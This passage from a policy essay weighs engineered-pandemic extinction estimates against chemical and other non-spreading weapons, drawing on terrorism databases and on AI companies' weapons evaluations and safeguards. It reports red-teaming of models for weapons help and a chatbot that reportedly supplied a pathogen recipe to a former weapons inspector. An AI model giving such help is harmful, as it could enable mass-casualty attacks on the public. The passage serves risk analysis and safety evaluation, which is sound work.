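Another sceptical argument is that extinction would require several separate conditions. A pathogen capable of killing everyone must be biologically possible, and people must become able to make it this century. Somebody must then make and release it, and public-health measures and medicine must both fail.

Suppose a sceptic gives these conditions probabilities of 1%, 10%, 20%, 10% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives 2 in a million, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's estimate.

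The 1% figure matters most here. No known disease combines extreme lethality with worldwide spread and resistance to treatment, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that each of these traits already exists in a different disease. If the first probability were 50%, the result would be 1 in 10,000, the same as the superforecasters' median.

The last two probabilities may also be too low. Anyone able to design such a pathogen would probably try to make it resist treatment, so medicine would be more likely to fail against it than against an ordinary disease. If public health and medicine each had a 50% chance of failing, and the first probability were also 50%, the result would be 1 in 400.

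The calculation also covers only one route to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks the most plausible routes may involve one or more pathogens together with other disasters. Ord's estimate includes collapse without recovery, so a pandemic would not have to kill everyone to count towards it.

### Survivors and recovery

Evan Murphy accepted longtermism for the sake of argument but still thought the movement gave biological risks too much weight. In *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* (2021), Murphy argued that some people would almost certainly escape a pandemic, because governments and private citizens have bunkers, submarine crews live apart from everyone else, and there are 100 to 200 uncontacted peoples. A few hundred or a few thousand survivors could probably rebuild over many generations.

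The numbers support Murphy on extinction. A disease that killed 99% of the 7.8 billion people alive in 2020 would have left 78 million. The population would have fallen below the tournament's threshold of 5,000 only if more than 99.99% of those survivors had also died.

One biosecurity worker who replied to Murphy agreed that the argument makes AI substantially more important than biology from a longtermist view. Another commenter pointed out that attackers who wanted everyone dead might go after the survivors by other means. Shelters would also be less useful against mirror bacteria, which might still be in the soil when people came out.

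If some people survive, the long-run damage depends on whether they recover. A blog post from the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) judged recovery "significantly more likely than not", but called the probability highly uncertain. Nobody fully understands what drives civilisation's progress, and there is almost no precedent for losing a large share of the world's population. The post also said survivors might rebuild an advanced civilisation with worse values or institutions, or spend longer exposed to other catastrophes.

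Ord's estimate remains higher than the superforecasters' even when theirs is extended to include unrecovered collapse. The superforecasters gave an engineered pathogen a 0.8% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If humanity never recovered from any such event, the existential risk would be about 0.8%, a quarter of Ord's figure.

Doubts about recovery can also strengthen the case for working on nuclear war, because forecasters think a nuclear catastrophe is more likely than an engineered one. The specialists' median forecasts imply a 2% chance of an engineered catastrophe that stops short of extinction, and about a 7.5% chance of a nuclear one. If humanity would fail to recover from more than about 8% of such catastrophes, nuclear war would be the larger existential risk.

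That calculation assumes recovery is equally likely in both cases, which may be wrong. A pandemic would leave buildings, machines and stored food intact, while a nuclear war could ruin harvests for years. But a pandemic might kill a larger share of the people who know how to run things.

### Arguments that outsiders cannot check

Sceptics often ask for a specific account of how a pandemic could kill nearly everyone. Thorstad says he has struggled to get effective altruists to tell him what the threat is supposed to be. The biosecurity worker who replied to Murphy cited norms against brainstorming information hazards in public and offered to discuss concerns privately.

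Ord held back details from his book for the same reason, and the caution is sensible. But people could use that reply to defend almost any estimate. If the true risk were 1 in 3,000, people who believed it was 1 in 30 could still say their best evidence was too dangerous to publish.

The warning about mirror bacteria shows that secrecy is not always necessary. The scientists who issued it published their reasoning for other researchers to examine, which was fairly safe because nobody could yet build the organism. Publishing details of a danger that someone could exploit immediately would be much harder to justify.

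Specialists who doubt the high estimates could review the private evidence and publish only their own probabilities. If they moved towards 1 in 30, outsiders would learn something about the strength of the evidence without seeing the details. For now, the possibility of private evidence is a reason to be less confident in very low estimates, but it does not support any particular high one.

### Whether AI makes an attack easier

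Sceptics have long argued that practical laboratory skill limits what an attacker can do, even when the necessary information is public. AI systems that can coach people through laboratory problems might weaken that limit.

In 2025, Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

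In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI models help novices do practical laboratory work. Its randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), gave some of the 153 participants access to AI models and the others only the internet. They attempted a series of laboratory tasks chosen to represent skills used in work with viruses. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group.

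The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A very large benefit to novices from those models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible. The trial did not test people who already had laboratory training, and later models may help more.

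In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but o3 had already done it by the time the study came out. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be thousands of times smaller than one that killed a tenth of humanity.

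AI assistance also does not give anyone a motive to attack. Several tournament forecasters doubted that a state would choose a weapon it could not aim when it had weapons it could aim. Their argument is less reassuring for small groups that want indiscriminate harm, because such groups may have lacked only the skill.

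## The case for giving chemical and other non-spreading weapons more attention

Terrorists have used chemical weapons far more often than biological ones, and no terrorist has ever started a pandemic. In the best-known chemical attack, on 20 March 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Aum had hundreds of millions of dollars and recruited trained scientists. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, argues in CTC Sentinel (2026) that Aum still failed to build a true weapon of mass destruction, even with these resources and a crowded, enclosed target.

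The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, had sent them. Bergen compares him with the gunman who killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. The gunman had no training from a terrorist group, but he killed about ten times as many people as one of the country's leading experts on biological weapons.

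Researchers at the University of Maryland keep a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots by ideologically motivated people acting outside any state's control. In *Foundational Datasets*, Binder (2025) counts 284 attacks and attempted attacks between 1990 and 2024. About 84% involved a chemical agent and 10% a biological one, while radiological attacks were rarer still. The attacks killed at least 546 people, or about 16 a year, and injured at least 5,845. The real totals are probably higher, because public sources give no death toll for 28 of the attacks.

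Even most of the biological attacks have used weapons that do not spread. Every one since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison that is made by a living thing and cannot pass from one victim to the next.

Ordinary criminals also cause casualties. A smaller database of crimes without an ideological motive, mostly from 2014 to 2023, contains 71 events that killed at least 64 people and injured at least 3,180. Individuals carried out most of them, often to hurt an employer or a business rival. In a third database, of individual perpetrators, Binder found 12 people who had each killed five or more victims, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

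These figures support giving chemical weapons more attention because they show that attackers exist and that some of them need little skill. But ideological plots and attacks have generally declined since about 2000, with no more than ten in any year since 2017. At least 43% of the attacks took place around an active insurgency, and all those since 2021 were in Ukraine or Russia. Binder worries most about insurgents because they often have more money and a safer place to work than terrorists do, and because insurgents' chemical weapons have become more sophisticated over the past 40 years.

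Even an insurgency as large as the Islamic State, which at one point controlled more people than live in New York City, produced only chlorine devices and weak mustard gas.

### How longtermists answer the record

Longtermists can accept all of these figures. They reply that past averages are a poor guide to a very rare event far larger than anything in the database.

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, puts the chance that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic at 0.15% a year (*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, 2025). The model combines guesses about how many people could make a suitable virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop and how often an attack would start an epidemic. It gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year, more than 100 times the yearly average in Binder's data.

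If the risk had been 0.15% every year from 1990 to 2024, there would have been a 95% chance of no such epidemic in that time, so the absence of one is very weak evidence against the estimate.

Righetti's model estimates about 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a wide range of 146 to 35,000. The historical record gives this estimate little support, since even the low end is about nine times the recorded average. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was also about 2,000.

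Comparing a forecast for one weapon with past deaths from another is a little unfair, since a future chemical attack could also be much worse than any so far. To reach 2,000 expected deaths a year, though, chemical attacks would need something like a 10% annual chance of killing 20,000 people, about 1,500 times as many as Aum killed in Tokyo.

If Righetti's estimate is right, pandemics rank above chemical attacks even without counting extinction. Righetti says the estimate covers only one kind of attack, and that anthrax and biological attacks by states need separate analysis.

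### Hersman and Nelson's objection

The most direct criticism of the focus on engineered pandemics concerns AI companies, which test whether their models could help someone build a weapon. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that these companies and their advisers concentrate too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". Rebecca Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works on biotechnology and AI at a British think tank.

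Hersman and Nelson accept that the danger of a pandemic is real. Their article opens with Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector who went to brief White House officials in 2023 with a dozen test tubes in a sealed container. The tubes held ingredients that someone could have assembled into the cause of a deadly pandemic, and Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. Hersman and Nelson are glad that companies responded to warnings like this one, but they object that states, organised terrorist groups and other weapons have received much less attention.

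Those who want more attention paid to non-spreading weapons argue that testing an AI model on virology cannot replace testing it on other weapons. Making a nerve agent, a bomb or a biological agent that does not spread involves different steps from making a virus, so a model could be poor at virology and still be useful to someone planning a chemical attack. Yet some companies publish results on pandemics without explaining whether the same models could help with chemical weapons or improvised explosives.

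Hersman and Nelson add that AI could help attackers get around export controls and hide what they are doing. A person who uses AI to explore a chemical or explosive attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", so a company that ignores the first plot could miss its best chance to stop the second. If so, even someone who cares only about pandemics has a reason to pay attention to chemical and explosive plots.

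The evidence that watching for chemical plots would help catch biological ones is mixed. In 51 of the 593 plots and attacks that Binder describes, the people involved explored both chemical and biological agents. Those 51 are about 11% of the events with a chemical element, so an interest in chemical weapons is only a weak sign that somebody will turn to biology. But they are nearly 40% of the events with a biological element, so a company that watched for both would have had a second chance to notice many of the biological plotters. About half of the biological events, however, involved toxins, which cannot cause pandemics.

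Plotters also change weapons, though not always in the direction that Hersman and Nelson fear. Of 32 plots that the plotters themselves are known to have abandoned, at least 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. In Sydney in 2017, an Islamic State cell dropped a chemical plan, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then returned to a chemical plan before the authorities stopped the cell. These plotters looked for whatever seemed likely to work, rather than practising on an easy weapon before moving to a harder one.

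The claim that terrorists will use AI for ordinary weapons first has better support. Bergen describes interviews by Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, with 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram. Juelich found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that Islamic State members had trained its fighters in person. None of this involved chemical or biological weapons.

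Hersman and Nelson want governments and AI companies to form partnerships, because neither can judge the threats alone. People with security clearances could then combine governments' secret intelligence about which groups are trying to obtain which weapons with companies' knowledge of their models and of what suspicious users ask them.

### A sceptic who doubts both sides

Al Mauroni, who writes about policy on weapons of mass destruction, read Hersman and Nelson's article and expected the partnerships never to happen. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, he also questions the premise, shared by Hersman and Nelson and the people they criticise, that AI will let many more people build such weapons.

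Even with good instructions, an angry loner would have to handle a very dangerous material safely, spread it effectively and tell nobody. Mauroni accepts that an unrestricted AI model might help with some of the laboratory work. But he thinks obtaining a suitable pathogen and dispersing it would still be serious obstacles, and he asks why such a person would not simply buy a rifle. States with biological weapons programmes already have agents that work, so he sees little reason for them to seek new ones from an AI model. He challenges anyone who disagrees to name a terrorist group that has both the ability and the wish to carry out such an attack.

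The comparison with rifles fits the record well, but it applies to chemical weapons as much as to viruses, so Mauroni's argument does not support moving attention from one to the other. He would rather governments gathered intelligence on the few dangerous actors and improved laboratory security, and he thinks a future pandemic that affects millions is much more likely than this kind of terrorism.

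Mauroni's challenge to name a group is a fair test of the threat this year. It is a weaker test over a century, the period Ord's estimate covers, because few people would have named Aum before 1995. Bergen starts from much the same history but is more worried, because he thinks AI and synthetic biology may lower the high technical barriers that caused past terrorists to fail.

*Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) describes an experiment in which an AI drug-discovery system proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons and many new compounds. But the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, cited by Bergen, pointed out that the compounds might be impossible to make, unstable or ineffective, and that drug companies discard almost all the candidates they generate this way.

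### What one AI company covers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a useful example because it publishes its rules and many of its test results. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the same two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It crosses the second if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

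The policy formally gives chemical weapons equal standing, but its threshold excludes most chemical attacks, since it is hard to see how one could do as much damage as COVID-19. It sets no separate threshold for explosives. The policy covers the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and Anthropic leaves less severe ones to its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do with its models.

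The testing leans further towards biology. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a recent model, reports five automated evaluations related to weapons. All five are biological, so none measures help with chemical weapons. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the model scored 58%, well above the average for human experts.

Chemistry does appear in the "red teaming", in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate it from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2. There were too few chemists, and their scores varied too much, to show whether the model is more dangerous in chemistry or in biology, which is a good reason to run the separate chemical tests that Hersman and Nelson call for.

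The shortage of tests matters less because Anthropic does not rely on them to decide whether to add safeguards. It already assumes that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed the first threshold for both kinds of weapon, so it uses automated filters, access controls and searches for ways around the filters. Further tests would still help it judge whether the filters are strict enough for chemistry.

Hersman and Nelson's complaint about lone attackers applies less to Anthropic, because its second threshold is about well-funded teams. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical and biological weapons programmes, which access to advanced AI could speed up. Even so, the company applied its strictest response only to biology, launching the Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked.

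Righetti lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind alongside Anthropic as developers that test whether their models help people with virology. This shows that they are interested in biology, but not that they neglect chemistry. OpenAI, like Anthropic, reserves its main safety framework for very large harms. Righetti puts OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" at $100 billion and treats 12,000 expected deaths as roughly equivalent. At that rate, the 13 deaths in the Tokyo sarin attack would come to about $110 million, or about a thousandth of the threshold. Injuries and economic disruption would raise the figure, but probably not a thousandfold.

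### What longtermists have written about chemical risk

Longtermists have written much less about chemical weapons than about pandemics. Alexey Turchin, who studies possible causes of human extinction, is an exception. His *Global Catastrophic Risks by Chemical Contamination* puts the chance of a severe global contamination event this century below 0.1% and concludes that work on other catastrophic risks should come first.

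His estimate includes pollution and natural disasters as well as weapons. To threaten civilisation, a chemical would have to reach almost the whole planet, remain there, and either go undetected until it was too late or be impossible to stop. Most poisons don't meet these conditions because their effects quickly become obvious, so people can find the source and protect themselves. Turchin considers an attack on that scale with existing chemical weapons infeasible, and knows of no academic work that seriously argues they could threaten the species. Anyone who wanted such an outcome could pursue it more cheaply with a pathogen.

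The upper limit of 0.1% equals Ord's estimate for nuclear war, but the two are not comparable, because a severe contamination event might not destroy civilisation. Turchin thinks the larger danger may be indirect. If another disaster had already caused society to collapse, lasting pollution could reduce survivors' fertility and make recovery harder.

Effective altruists have also debated online why modern armies gave up chemical weapons. One explanation is that the weapons are not much use against soldiers who keep moving, stay hidden and carry cheap protective equipment, and that moral revulsion had little to do with it. If so, Hersman and Nelson have less reason to draw hope from the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, because governments may find it easy to ban weapons their armies do not want.

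Critics of that explanation point out that civilians cannot move around and hide as soldiers do, and few own gas masks. Terrorists attack civilians, so armies' loss of interest in chemical weapons is not very reassuring.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, has treated the two kinds of weapon together. Its researchers Chaudhry and Klein warned in 2024 that AI could undo decades of progress towards abolishing chemical weapons. They called for mandatory testing of general-purpose AI systems specifically for help with chemical weapons, two years before Hersman and Nelson made a similar demand. People worried about extinction therefore need not ignore smaller weapons, even if most of their money and research goes to pandemics.

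### Why a donor can specialise and a government cannot

The main argument for that imbalance is that donors have to choose. Suppose $1 million spent on pandemic defences would prevent 100 expected deaths, and the same amount spent on chemical defences would prevent 10. Splitting $1 million equally between them would prevent 55. A donor who wants to save as many people as possible should give everything to pandemic defences, at least until the best projects there are funded and the next ones would do no more good than chemical defences.

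This reasoning is sound for a donor because donors add to what others are doing. Governments already run police forces and intelligence agencies, and they carry out inspections under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The public therefore still has some defense against sarin if a foundation ignores it.

A government cannot leave defence against some weapons to someone else. If it prepared only for pandemics, and terrorists then attacked a subway with nerve gas, the higher expected death toll of pandemics would not excuse its failure to prepare. It needs some defence against every serious attack it could reasonably prevent, though it can still spend more on the larger danger, and it can divide the work among specialists, as Mauroni recommends.

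An AI company is in a similar position with its own models. Outside experts may help test a model before its release, as they did with Mythos 5.1, but the company decides whether to release it and what safeguards to build in. If the model helps someone carry out a chemical attack, the company can't excuse that by saying it was focused on preventing something worse. The donor's argument fails here because it depends on somebody else covering the smaller threats.

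AI companies' safeguards get in the way of legitimate users. A block on nearly all chemistry questions, like the one Fable 5 had for biology, would affect students, farmers and manufacturers. The extra protection might not justify that disruption for chemicals that could kill dozens of people, even if it did for viruses that could kill millions. Companies can still test how much their models help with chemical weapons, since testing doesn't require them to refuse customers' questions.

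A donor who considers pandemics the greater danger could still have reason to fund chemical tests. If companies and governments are not paying for good ones, the first $1 million spent on developing them might prevent more deaths than another $1 million for a pandemic programme that already receives more than $100 million a year.
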